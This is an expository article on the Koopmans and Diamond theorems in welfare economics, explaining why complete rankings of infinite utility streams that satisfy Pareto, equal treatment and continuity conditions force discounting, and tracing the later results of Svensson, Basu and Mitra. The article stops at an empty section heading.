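# The Koopmans and Diamond impossibility results for ranking infinite utility streams without discounting

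## The case against discounting and the problem of an infinite future

The Koopmans and Diamond impossibility results are theorems in welfare economics about whether a complete ranking of infinite futures, one that compares every future with every other, can give each generation equal weight. With finitely many generations it can, since one can add up everyone's welfare and prefer the larger total. With infinitely many, this method fails, and in 1960 and 1965 the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed that some reasonable-looking conditions on a ranking force it to favour earlier generations. Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, survey the literature that followed and trace its impossibility results mainly to a tension between treating generations alike and counting each generation's gain as a gain overall.

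### Sidgwick, Ramsey and pure time preference

The ideal of giving all generations equal weight is older than the theorems. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) asked how far we should consider posterity when its interests conflict with those of people now alive. He answered that, from a universal standpoint, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He allowed one exception for uncertainty, because we know less about how our actions will affect later people, or whether those people will exist. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, he made the same allowance and added that what we intend as a benefit may not be one.

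Frank Ramsey brought the case against discounting into mathematical economics. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save, and assumed that the nation does not discount later enjoyments against earlier ones. He wrote that such discounting is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", though later in the paper he also worked out what happens with a discount rate. In an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge society, he seemed to discount the future himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper concerned the rate a society should use.

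Sidgwick and Ramsey reject pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. One can reject it and still discount future money. Ramsey noted that anyone who can lend at 5 per cent must value £1 now and £1.05 in a year equally, whatever weight that person gives to later enjoyment. Economic growth is another reason to discount future money. Suppose people in fifty years will be twice as rich, and an extra pound adds half as much to the welfare of someone twice as rich. A planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally should then give up a pound today only for at least two pounds in fifty years.

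The risk of extinction is another reason to discount. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each period, the generation a hundred periods from now has about a 37 per cent chance of existing, and a planner who maximises expected welfare will multiply its welfare by 0.37. The arithmetic is the same as for pure time preference, but the weight is a probability and would be one if survival were certain. Neither reason applies to the theorems, because they rank lists of welfare levels, not of money, and take those levels as certain.

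### Why addition fails, and how discounting repairs it

A utility stream is an infinite list of welfare levels, one for each generation or period, starting now. Every generation is better off in the stream (2, 2, 2, ...) than in (1, 1, 1, ...), but both sums are infinite, so comparing totals produces a tie. The stream (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) has no total, because its running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

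Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming that wealth can raise a community's rate of enjoyment only up to some finite ceiling, which he called Bliss, and looking for the path with the smallest total shortfall from it. If Bliss is 3, the stream (1, 3, 3, 3, ...) falls short by 2 and (2, 2, 2, 3, 3, ...) falls short by 3, so the first ranks higher without any discounting. The resulting rule required a great deal of saving. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, a rate he admitted was far above what anyone would normally suggest. The method also works only for streams that approach the ceiling fast enough. If the ceiling is 3, (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both have an infinite shortfall, so they tie again.

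Discounted utilitarianism removes the difficulty entirely, at least for streams whose levels stay within fixed bounds. It multiplies each period's utility by a constant factor below one for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.99, the stream of ones has the total

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100,

and the stream of twos has the total 200. The sums are finite and the ranking is the one everybody expected.

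The objection to discounting is that it gives later generations less weight. With the same factor, (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) scores 1 and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) scores 0.99, so it matters which generation gets the good period. The weight on a period halves about every 69 periods. The first 459 periods carry 99 per cent of the total weight, and the infinitely many after them share the remaining 1 per cent. Over long stretches, a small change in the discount rate makes a large difference. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) includes a calculation in which a dollar given up today must yield about $16 in two hundred years at a rate of 1.4 per cent, and about $206 at 2.7 per cent.

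An example of Lauwers's, about a forest, counts against using a very low discount rate as a compromise. If every generation cuts at a sustainable rate, each gets a utility of 0.25. Alternatively, the first *n* generations can cut less and get 0.1 each, and the next *n* can cut at full capacity and get 1 each, after which the forest dies and every later generation gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan of this destructive kind has *n* = 79 and a discounted total of about 30.2, against 25 for the sustainable plan. Raising the factor to 0.999 moves the best *n* to about 798, so the forest still dies, but after some 1,600 generations instead of 158. However close the factor is to one, some destructive plan has a higher discounted total than the sustainable plan.

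### Conditions on a ranking

Plain addition fails and discounting gives up equal weight, so economists wrote down conditions that a good ranking should meet and asked which of them can be met at the same time.

A complete ranking compares every pair of streams, ties allowed, and is transitive, meaning that if *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. A social welfare function, such as the discounted sum, gives each stream a real number, with better streams getting higher numbers. Every social welfare function yields a complete ranking, but not every complete ranking can be represented by such a function.

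Dictionary order is the standard example of a complete ranking that no social welfare function can represent. Let welfare levels be any real numbers from 0 to 1. Rank streams by the first generation's level, break ties by the second generation's, then by the third's, and so on. Suppose a social welfare function gave better streams higher numbers. For each level *a*, the stream (*a*, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (*a*, 0, 0, 0, ...), so there is a fraction between their two numbers. The gaps for different values of *a* never overlap, so each *a* has a different fraction. Since all the fractions can be put in a list, all the real numbers from 0 to 1 could be listed too. That is impossible, so no such function exists.

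Dictionary order is very unfair to later generations, but some fairer rankings also cannot be represented by numbers. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) point out in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* that, for some sets of welfare levels, there are complete rankings that combine equal treatment with sensitivity to welfare, but no social welfare function that does so. Proving that no such function exists therefore does not prove that no such ranking exists, and several of the later theorems depend on this difference.

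Two of the conditions concern sensitivity to welfare. One is strong Pareto, which ranks one stream above another if no generation is worse off and at least one is better off. So (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) must rank above (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), although only one generation gains.

Weak Pareto asks for less: a stream is better if every generation is better off. It places (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...) but leaves open how (2, 1, 1, ...) compares with (1, 1, 1, ...). (Some economists, Lauwers among them, build in a further clause: a stream in which nobody is worse off is at least as good.)

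Under finite anonymity, the condition that expresses equal treatment, rearranging the welfare levels of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good. So (5, 1, 3, 3, 3, ...) ties with (1, 5, 3, 3, 3, ...). Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) note in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* that requiring this for two generations at a time is enough, because repeated swaps produce any rearrangement of finitely many. Discounting violates the condition. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the stream that starts with 5 scores higher.

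Sup-metric continuity measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap in any one period, and requires weak preferences to hold in the limit. For example, the streams (1.1, 1.1, ...), (1.01, 1.01, ...), (1.001, 1.001, ...) approach (1, 1, 1, ...), so if each of them is at least as good as some stream *y*, then (1, 1, 1, ...) must be too. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) gives the usual motive, that small changes in each generation's welfare should not upset the evaluation.

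Dictionary order is not continuous. It ranks every stream in the sequence (0.6, 0, 0, ...), (0.51, 0, 0, ...), (0.501, 0, 0, ...), ... above (0.5, 1, 1, ...), but ranks the sequence's limit, (0.5, 0, 0, ...), below it.

### Why equal treatment stops at finite swaps

Finite anonymity may look timid. If dates do not matter, why not let all the generations change places at once? The trouble is that an infinite rearrangement can look exactly like an improvement. Take

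(1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

Each stream contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros. We can therefore rearrange either stream into the other by pairing the nth 1 in one with the nth 1 in the other, and doing the same with the zeros. Strong anonymity, which requires indifference to every rearrangement, makes the streams equally good. But they differ only in the second generation, which has 0 in the left-hand stream and 1 in the right-hand one, so the right-hand stream is better by strong Pareto. This contradiction requires only two welfare levels and does not depend on continuity or a complete ranking. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, credit the result to Luc Van Liedekerke in 1995.

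Strong anonymity is arguably to blame here, even apart from the clash. Lauwers compares a stream that repeats ninety-nine ones and a zero with a stream that repeats a single one and ninety-nine zeros. The first stream can be rearranged into the second, so under strong anonymity a future where 99 per cent of generations flourish is no better than a future where 1 per cent do.

Strong anonymity still has defenders. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, observe that different climate policies lead to different people being born, so the tenth place in one stream and the tenth place in another need not belong to the same person. This supports rearranging streams freely, but it equally weakens the case for strong Pareto, which is appealing because somebody gains and nobody loses. If each place stands for a generation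 at a definite date, comparing streams place by place makes sense and the case for strong Pareto still holds.

Under weak Pareto, whether the conflict arises depends on which welfare levels are possible. If they are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, one can rank streams by their lowest level, which no rearrangement changes and which rises whenever every generation gains. The conflict returns if the possible levels include a set ordered like the integers, with no first or last member. Suppose each level in that set belongs to exactly one generation, and every generation then moves up to the next level. Everyone gains, but the new stream is a rearrangement of the old one. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that the conflict arises only in this case. When the levels include no such set, they construct a social welfare function that ignores every rearrangement and satisfies a condition somewhat stronger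 than weak Pareto.

Goodman and Lederman doubt that finite anonymity captures all of Ramsey's idea, because it admits rankings that depend on the order of generations. One of these is the overtaking criterion, under which a stream is better if its running total ends up ahead by a margin that does not shrink to zero. It ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), since the first stream's running total is always ahead by 1 or 2. But changing the generations' dates in the same way in both streams can turn each stream into the other. This reverses the ranking, although no generation's welfare has changed.

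Their remedy is to require that the ranking of two streams stay the same whenever one rearrangement applies to both. This is consistent with strong Pareto, but no complete ranking can satisfy the two together, a result they credit to Amanda Askell in 2018. Three streams show why:

*a* = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), *b* = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), *c* = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

Swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns *a* into *b* and *b* into *a*. If either were better, the other would have to be too, so in a complete ranking they tie. Swapping 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on does the same for *b* and *c*. So *a* ties with *c*, although *a* is better than *c* by strong Pareto.

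Lauwers shows that a ranking can satisfy strong Pareto and still be indifferent to some infinite rearrangements, namely all shuffles within successive blocks of equal length. Finite anonymity is therefore a minimum requirement of equal treatment that can be strengthened, and it is the only equality condition Diamond's theorem assumes.

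## Koopmans and Diamond, 1960 to 1965: how continuity leads to impatience

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, took up the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that people prefer to have future satisfactions sooner. He asked whether this impatience follows from simple conditions on how someone ranks consumption programmes, which list the consumption of every period, for ever. Without assuming anything about equal treatment, he proved that his conditions imply impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs".

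### Koopmans's postulates

Koopmans assumed a utility function that gives each programme a number, and placed five postulates on it.

- Continuity: a small enough change in a programme changes its utility only slightly. Koopmans measured the size of a change by the sup metric.
- Sensitivity: in at least one case, changing only the first period's consumption changes the programme's utility.
- No complementarity between periods: the ranking of options for the first period does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first period.
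- Stationarity: if two programmes share their first period, deleting it and moving the rest forward does not change their order.
- There is a best programme and a worst programme.

Sensitivity is much weaker than strong Pareto, but it excludes a ranking by long-run average consumption, which no change in a single period can affect. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* calls stationarity the most debatable of the five. In its example, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

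From these postulates Koopmans derived a recursive form for utility:

U(c₁, c₂, c₃, ...) = W(u(c₁), U(c₂, c₃, ...)).

Total utility depends only on the utility of the present period, u(c₁), and on the utility that the rest of the programme would have if it started now. Becker and Boyd (2002) give a short proof in *Recursive Utility*, which defines u(c) as the utility of consuming c now and then following some fixed continuation. If two options for the present have the same u, they are interchangeable whatever follows, because there is no complementarity. If two continuations have the same utility on their own, stationarity makes them interchangeable after any first period.

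The discounted sum has this form, with W equal to u + 0.99U for a discount factor of 0.99. Becker and Boyd also describe a less familiar case, due to the economists Larry Epstein and Allan Hynes. If each period's utility is positive, the total is

−(e^(−u₁) + e^(−u₁−u₂) + e^(−u₁−u₂−u₃) + ...).

Here a small gain in the utility of the continuation raises the total by e^(−u₁) times that gain, so a planner discounts the future more heavily when the present generation is better off. The five postulates therefore do not imply a fixed discount rate.

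### How a preference for the earlier date arises

Koopmans called a programme impatient if, when its first period has higher utility than its second, swapping the two makes it worse. A simple case shows how his postulates produce this. Let each period's utility lie between 0 and 3, let the best programme have 3 in every period, and compare

*a* = (2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, ...) and *b* = (1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, ...).

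The stream *a* is a 2 followed by *b*, and *b* is a 1 followed by *a*. Suppose *b* were at least as good as *a*. By stationarity, a 2 followed by *b* would then be at least as good as a 2 followed by *a*, which is better than a 1 followed by *a*. The first of these three streams is *a* and the last is *b*, so *a* would be better than *b*, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore *a* is better than *b*.

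This comparison changes every period, and continuity is needed to get from it to a single swap. Swapping only the first two periods of *a* gives (1, 2, *a*), a 1 and a 2 followed by all of *a*. Suppose this were at least as good as *a*. As the two alternating levels of *b* rise gradually to 3, the programme goes from being worse than *a* to being the best programme. By continuity, it passes through some *c* = (*s*, *t*, *s*, *t*, ...) that is exactly as good as *a*, with *s* above 1 and *t* above 2. Since *c* ties with *a*, (*s*, *t*, *c*) ties with (*s*, *t*, *a*). The first is *c* itself, and the second is better than (1, 2, *a*), which we supposed to be at least as good as *a*. So *c* would be better than *a*, which contradicts the tie. Hence *a* is better than (1, 2, *a*), and it matters which of the two generations gets the 2.

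Under the recursive form, only the total utility of the continuation matters, so the same preference holds when followed by any continuation as good as *a*. By continuity, it also holds for continuations slightly better or worse. This establishes impatience in a whole region, though not everywhere. HET Website goes further than Koopmans by presenting positive time preference as a necessary consequence of the five postulates. Its argument assumes that utilities can be added across periods, which the postulates do not guarantee.

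The recursive form does not imply impatience without the postulates behind it. Ranking streams by their lowest level is also recursive, because a stream's lowest level is the smaller of its first level and the lowest level of the rest. This ranking shows no impatience, since swapping two periods never changes the lowest level. But it violates the ban on complementarity, because raising the first generation from 1 to 2 is an improvement if everyone later has 2 and makes no difference if someone later has 0.

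In a later essay, *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans summed up the earlier work as showing that no utility function of all consumption paths combines equal treatment, which he called "timing neutrality", with his other postulates.

### From the recursive form to the discounted sum

Koopmans needed a stronger independence condition to get the discounted sum. He introduced it near the end of the 1960 paper and used it again in 1972. Under this condition, trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on consumption from the third period on. Epstein and Hynes's example violates the condition because the value it gives a good second period relative to a good first one depends on how well later generations do.

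Lauwers states the 1972 version of the resulting theorem, which covers bounded streams. If a complete ranking satisfies the stronger independence condition, sup-metric continuity, sensitivity and stationarity, and never ranks a stream lower when no generation is worse off, then it ranks streams by

u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + ...,

where α is a constant strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof begins with streams that differ only in their first few periods. A standard theorem for finitely many periods represents the ranking of these streams by a sum, with a separate utility function for each period. Stationarity requires the ranking to stay the same when the periods move forward by one, so each period's function must be the same constant multiple, α, of the one before. Koopmans then extended the sum to streams that are eventually constant, where receiving *c* in every period after T contributes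 αᵀu(*c*)/(1 − α), and from these to all bounded streams. The theorem shows that the discounting is geometric but does not determine the size of α.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, found technical flaws in this work. Koopmans never stated exactly which programmes the ranking covers, and by requiring it to compare all conceivable programmes he unknowingly ruled out unbounded utility. For example, with a discount factor of one half, a programme with utilities 2, 4, 8, 16, ... contributes 2 in every period, so its discounted total is infinite and a ranking by discounted totals cannot place it sensibly.

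Their repair lets the ranking cover a smaller set of programmes, provided the set includes all those that are eventually constant. They require every programme in the set to be as good as some constant programme. They also require what they call tail robustness, which means that a programme better than a constant one stays better when that constant level replaces everything after some sufficiently late date, and likewise for a programme that is worse. Under these conditions, continuity is needed only for eventually constant programmes, and the theorem holds for every continuous utility function, bounded or not. The repair keeps Koopmans's main idea but replaces part of what infinite-dimensional continuity did in his proof with an explicit assumption that the remote future has limited influence on the ranking.

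### Why equal weights fail: 101 small gains

The factor α has to be below one because of a conflict between equal weights and continuity. Start from (1, 1, 1, ...), and suppose generation one gives up 1 so that every later generation gains 0.01:

(0, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01, ...).

If every generation has equal weight, 100 gains cancel the loss and the 101st puts the total ahead, where it stays, so the sacrifice is an improvement under the overtaking criterion. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, uses a similar case to restate Koopmans's reasoning in simple form. In his version, only the first generation can invest, each unit it gives up yields a small return forever, and without time preference any sacrifice is worth making.

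A smaller gain only takes longer to pay off. If each later generation gains 0.001, the total is ahead after 1,001 gains, and if each gains 0.0001, after 10,001. As the gain shrinks, the streams approach

(0, 1, 1, 1, ...).

Each stream in the sequence is at least as good as (1, 1, 1, ...), so by continuity their limit must be too. But in the limit, generation one is worse off by 1 and no one is better off. A ranking that is sensitive to generation one's welfare must therefore place the limit below (1, 1, 1, ...).

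The argument fails with a discount factor of 0.99. A gain for every later generation is then worth 99 times its size, so a gain of 0.01 is worth 0.99, which does not make up for the loss of 1. Smaller gains are worth even less, so the loss still outweighs the gain as the gain approaches zero.

### Diamond's theorem

The argument about small gains assumes that we add up welfare. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that the conflict does not depend on addition. When welfare levels can be any numbers from 0 to 1, no complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and sup-metric continuity. Diamond credited the result to Menahem Yaari.

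The proof uses one carefully chosen stream,

*u* = (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, ...).

It consists of blocks that climb from 0 to 1 in ever smaller steps. The first block climbs in a single step of 1, the next in steps of 1/2, the next in steps of 1/4, and so on. Let *v* be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1:

*v* = (1, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, ...).

By strong Pareto, *v* is better than *u*. But rearranging finitely many generations of *u* can bring it as close to *v* as we like. For steps of 1/4, take the block (0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1). Move its final 1 to generation one, shift the block's other four levels one place later, and put generation one's old 0 at the front of the block. This gives

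*u*₂ = (1, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, ...),

with everything after the block unchanged. Compared with *v*, four generations are worse off by 1/4 and no other generation differs, so the distance between the two streams is 1/4. Doing the same with the block whose steps are 1/2ᵏ gives a stream *u*ₖ within 1/2ᵏ of *v*.

Every *u*ₖ ties with *u* by finite anonymity, so *u* is at least as good as each of them. The *u*ₖ approach *v*, so continuity implies that *u* is at least as good as *v*, which contradicts strong Pareto. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra reproduced the construction in a 2003 paper, where they then dropped the continuity assumption.

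The large gain to generation one comes from many tiny losses to later generations. Under continuity, those losses stop mattering once each is small enough, however many there are. The proof does not require the ranking to be complete, because the conditions imply every comparison it uses. It does require welfare levels that are arbitrarily close together. If the only levels were 0 and 1, any two different streams would be at distance 1, and continuity would not exclude any ranking.

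Any two of Diamond's three conditions can hold together. Ranking by the lowest level satisfies finite anonymity and continuity, but it violates strong Pareto because it is indifferent between (1, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...). The discounted sum satisfies strong Pareto and continuity. The overtaking criterion, which leaves some streams unranked, satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The argument from 101 gains shows that it is not continuous.

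Later authors found that the theorem does not need the full strength of strong Pareto. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) credits Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel with a version that uses weak Pareto. Diamond's method extends to this case. The argument starts from a stream in which every level is below 1 and blocks of ever finer steps keep recurring. Every generation then receives a gain, with the gains shrinking to zero over time. For any tolerance, only finitely many generations gain more than the tolerance, and a finite rearrangement can supply each of those larger gains through a long chain of small losses. So even a stream that is better for every generation can be the limit of streams that tie with the original. Toyotaka Sakai obtained a further version that replaces the Pareto condition with sensitivity to the present, which requires, roughly, that what happens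 in some opening stretch of periods can affect the ranking.

### Eventual impatience

Diamond also derived a form of impatience without assuming stationarity. If a complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto, sup-metric continuity and non-complementarity, it shows what he called eventual impatience. Given two welfare levels, such a ranking makes it better to give the higher level to generation one and the lower level to a sufficiently distant generation than to do the reverse.

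The reason is easiest to see in a ranking that adds up welfare with a positive weight for each generation. If the weights of later generations had an infinite sum, an equal gain to each of them, however small, would outweigh a loss of 1 to generation one, and the limit argument would again make a pure loss acceptable. So the weights must have a finite sum, which means they shrink towards zero, and from some date on every generation has a smaller weight than the first.

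They need not shrink steadily. With the weights

1, 2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...,

generation two counts for twice as much as generation one, yet the weights sum to 4 and the ranking meets all of Diamond's conditions. Stationarity would exclude this, because it requires each weight to be the same multiple of the one before. Strong Pareto, continuity and non-complementarity thus rule out equal weights for all generations, but they do not require a preference for the earlier of every two dates.

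### Judging closeness period by period

Diamond examined another kind of continuity too, based on the product topology. A topology settles which sequences of streams approach which limits, and in the product topology a sequence approaches a limit if it does so in each period taken separately. Consider a single unit of welfare moved ever later:

(1, 0, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, 0, ...), ...

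Generation one's level is 0 from the second stream on, generation two's level is 0 from the third stream on, and so on for every generation. The streams therefore converge to (0, 0, 0, ...) in the product topology, even though each contains one unit of welfare. In the sup metric, their distance from the zero stream never falls below 1.

Continuity in the product topology then conflicts with equal treatment. Finite anonymity implies that all the streams in the sequence tie with (1, 0, 0, ...). By continuity, (0, 0, 0, ...) must then be at least as good as (1, 0, 0, ...), which strong Pareto forbids. This impossibility is less surprising than the one for the sup metric, because under the product topology a benefit already counts as vanishing when it moves far enough away. Becker and Boyd report Epstein's view that choosing the product topology is an ethically significant step. Continuity in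 the product topology implies continuity in the sup metric, but not the reverse, so Diamond's theorem for the sup metric rests on the weaker assumption.

Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, define neglect of the future precisely. They call a preference eventually blind if, whenever one stream is better than another, there is a date after which no change to the streams can undo that ranking, even if the compensation grows with the delay. They prove that the product topology is the finest locally convex topology (a large class that includes the usual ones) in which every continuous preference is eventually blind. A finer topology in that class, meaning one in which fewer sequences converge, allows some continuous preference that still responds to large enough benefits in the far future.

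Even discounting can fail this test. With a discount factor of 0.99, a stream with level 1/0.99ⁿ⁻¹ in period *n* and 0 in every other period has a discounted total of 1, whatever *n* is. As *n* grows, these streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...) period by period, but the total for that stream is 0. The discounted sum is therefore not continuous in the product topology if levels can grow without limit from one stream to another. It is continuous if all levels lie between 0 and 1, because the periods after a late enough date can then add almost nothing to the total.

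Continuity in the sup metric allows patience but does not require it. In this metric, a stream with a single unit of utility is the same distance from the zero stream however late the unit arrives, which Andrade and colleagues read as a form of patience. But they add that Koopmans's discounted sum, which gives later utility less weight, is also continuous in the sup metric.

The Mackey topology lies between the two. Streams converge in it if, for every choice of factors that shrink to zero over time, the largest gap goes to zero once each period's gap is multiplied by its factor. A single unit moved ever later still vanishes in the limit, but the growing compensation in the last example does not. Shinotsuka proved in *Equity, continuity, and myopia* that a strict preference satisfying equal treatment and this kind of continuity never ranks one stream above another.

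## From 1980 to the present: equal rankings that have no numbers and no explicit description

Diamond's theorem shows that no complete ranking (one that compares every pair of streams) can satisfy finite anonymity, strong Pareto and sup-metric continuity. Whether a complete ranking could satisfy the first two conditions without continuity remained open until Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that one can. Later theorems showed that no social welfare function can represent such a ranking, and that no explicitly defined ranking can be proved in standard mathematics to be complete and satisfy both conditions.

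### Svensson's ranking

Svensson started from a partial ranking, which places *x* above *y* if some finite rearrangement of *x* is Pareto-better than *y*. Take

*x* = (0, 3, 1, 1, 1, ...) and *y* = (2, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...).

Each stream is better than the other for one generation. But swapping the first two generations of *x* gives (3, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...), which is better than *y* by strong Pareto, so *x* ranks above *y*.

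This rule cannot rank a stream above itself, because a finite rearrangement of the stream would then have to be a Pareto improvement on it. Rearranging finitely many generations leaves their total welfare unchanged, while a Pareto improvement among them would raise it.

The rule leaves many pairs unranked, such as (0, 2, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). Zame (2007) points out in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that it leaves almost all pairs unranked. Suppose we draw every level in both streams independently and at random from the numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that *x* is at least as high as *y* in each of the first *n* periods is 1/2ⁿ, so the chance that this holds in every period is zero. This is also true after any given finite rearrangement, and because there are only countably many of these, the chance that at least one of them makes *x* at least as high as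 *y* in every period is still zero.

Svensson filled the gaps using Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 lemma that every partial ranking extends to a complete one that keeps all its strict preferences. The method is to rank an unranked pair either way, add every comparison that then follows by transitivity, and repeat with another pair. No choice can cause a contradiction, because that would require the earlier comparisons to have already ranked the pair. The finished ranking inherits finite anonymity and strong Pareto from the partial one.

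### What the axiom of choice contributes

There are too many unranked pairs to list and work through one by one, so Szpilrajn's lemma relies on the axiom of choice. Under this axiom, every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set, even if no rule determines which. Bertrand Russell illustrated this with infinitely many pairs of shoes and pairs of socks. The rule "take the left one" picks a shoe from every pair, but the socks in a pair are alike, so picking one from every pair requires the axiom.

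Mathematicians also use a weaker principle, the axiom of dependent choice, which permits an infinite sequence of choices, each depending on the ones before. Zame notes that it is enough for almost all of formal economics and for familiar results such as the theorem that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. It does not allow simultaneous choices from an arbitrarily large collection of sets.

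Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes another way to get a complete ranking, in which it is easier to see what the axiom decides. Compare the running totals of two streams at every date, and call one stream at least as good as the other if its total is at least as high on a "decisive" set of dates. The decisive sets must form what mathematicians call a free ultrafilter:

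- of any set of dates and its complement, exactly one is decisive;
- no finite set is decisive;
- the dates that two decisive sets share form a decisive set, and so does any set that contains a decisive one.

A finite rearrangement changes the running total at only finitely many dates, so it leaves a stream equally good. If one generation gains and nobody loses, the running total is higher from that generation on, so strong Pareto holds too. Now compare

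*a* = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...) and *b* = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...).

The running total of *a* is ahead of *b*'s at dates 1, 5, 9 and so on, behind at dates 3, 7, 11 and so on, and level at every even date. Exactly one of these three sets of dates is decisive. If it is the first, *a* is better; if it is the second, *b* is better; if it is the third, they tie. Neither equal treatment nor strong Pareto gives any reason to prefer one answer.

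Proving that a free ultrafilter exists also requires more than dependent choice, so this method does not produce a ranking that anyone can write down. The method does not have to add up welfare. Lauwers builds another complete ranking by comparing the opening stretches of two streams with a rule that gives priority to the worst-off generation. Equal treatment and strong Pareto are therefore compatible with both maximising total welfare and giving priority to the worst off.

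### Why no social welfare function can represent an equal ranking

In 2003 Basu and Mitra proved that no social welfare function satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Their theorem does not assume continuity, and it holds even when the only possible welfare levels are 0 and 1.

The proof builds a pair of streams for each real number between 0 and 1. List the fractions between 0 and 1 as

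1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5, ...

and match the first fraction with generation one, the second with generation two, and so on. For a real number *r*, let *x*(*r*) be the stream in which a generation gets 1 if its fraction is below *r*, and 0 otherwise. Let *y*(*r*) be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. For *r* = 0.6 and the slightly larger number 0.65, this gives

*x*(0.6) = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...),

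*y*(0.6) = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...),

*x*(0.65) = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, ...).

Suppose a social welfare function *W* satisfies both conditions. Strong Pareto requires *W* to give *y*(0.6) a higher number than *x*(0.6), so there is an interval between the two numbers. The next step is to show that *x*(0.65) gets a higher number than *y*(0.6), so the interval for 0.65 lies entirely above the interval for 0.6.

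Strong Pareto alone doesn't rank *x*(0.65) and *y*(0.6), because generation three is better off in *y*(0.6) and generation eight is better off in *x*(0.65). But swapping generations three and eight in *y*(0.6) leaves it equally good, by finite anonymity. After the swap, no generation has more than in *x*(0.65), and infinitely many have less, because infinitely many fractions lie between 0.6 and 0.65. So *x*(0.65) is better than *y*(0.6), by strong Pareto.

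The same reasoning works for any two real numbers *r* < *s*. If the generation that gains in *y*(*r*) already has a 1 in *x*(*s*), strong Pareto applies without a swap. Otherwise, we swap that generation with a later one whose fraction lies between *r* and *s*. So every real number between 0 and 1 has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. This is impossible for the same reason that no social welfare function can represent dictionary order. Each interval would have to contain a different fraction, but there are fewer fractions than intervals.

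### Impatience without continuity

The swap in this proof moves a 1 from generation three to generation eight. Such a swap always moves a 1 to a later generation, because the generation that gains in *y*(*r*) is the first one with a 0 in *x*(*r*). The proof would therefore still work if we assumed only that such a delay never makes a stream worse. It follows that every social welfare function satisfying strong Pareto must show impatience somewhere, by assigning some stream a lower value after such a delay.

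Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra proved in 2007 that if utility levels can be any numbers from 0 to 1, every social welfare function that satisfies strong Pareto is impatient at a dense set of streams. This means that, however close we look to any given stream, we can find a stream at which the function is impatient.

We can adapt the proof above to show this. For any stream and a tolerance of 0.01, we divide the range from 0 to 1 into a hundred equal parts. Infinitely many generations must have levels in the same part. We then apply the argument to those generations alone, using two levels from that part in place of 0 and 1 and leaving everyone else's welfare unchanged. All the streams in the argument are within 0.01 of the original in the sup metric, and at least one of them shows impatience.

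Koopmans derived impatience from continuity, stationarity and several other postulates. Banerjee and Mitra assume only strong Pareto and the existence of a social welfare function, but their conclusion is weaker. A dense set can be small, like the set of fractions within the real numbers, and the theorem puts no lower limit on how much a delay reduces social welfare.

### Weaker Pareto conditions

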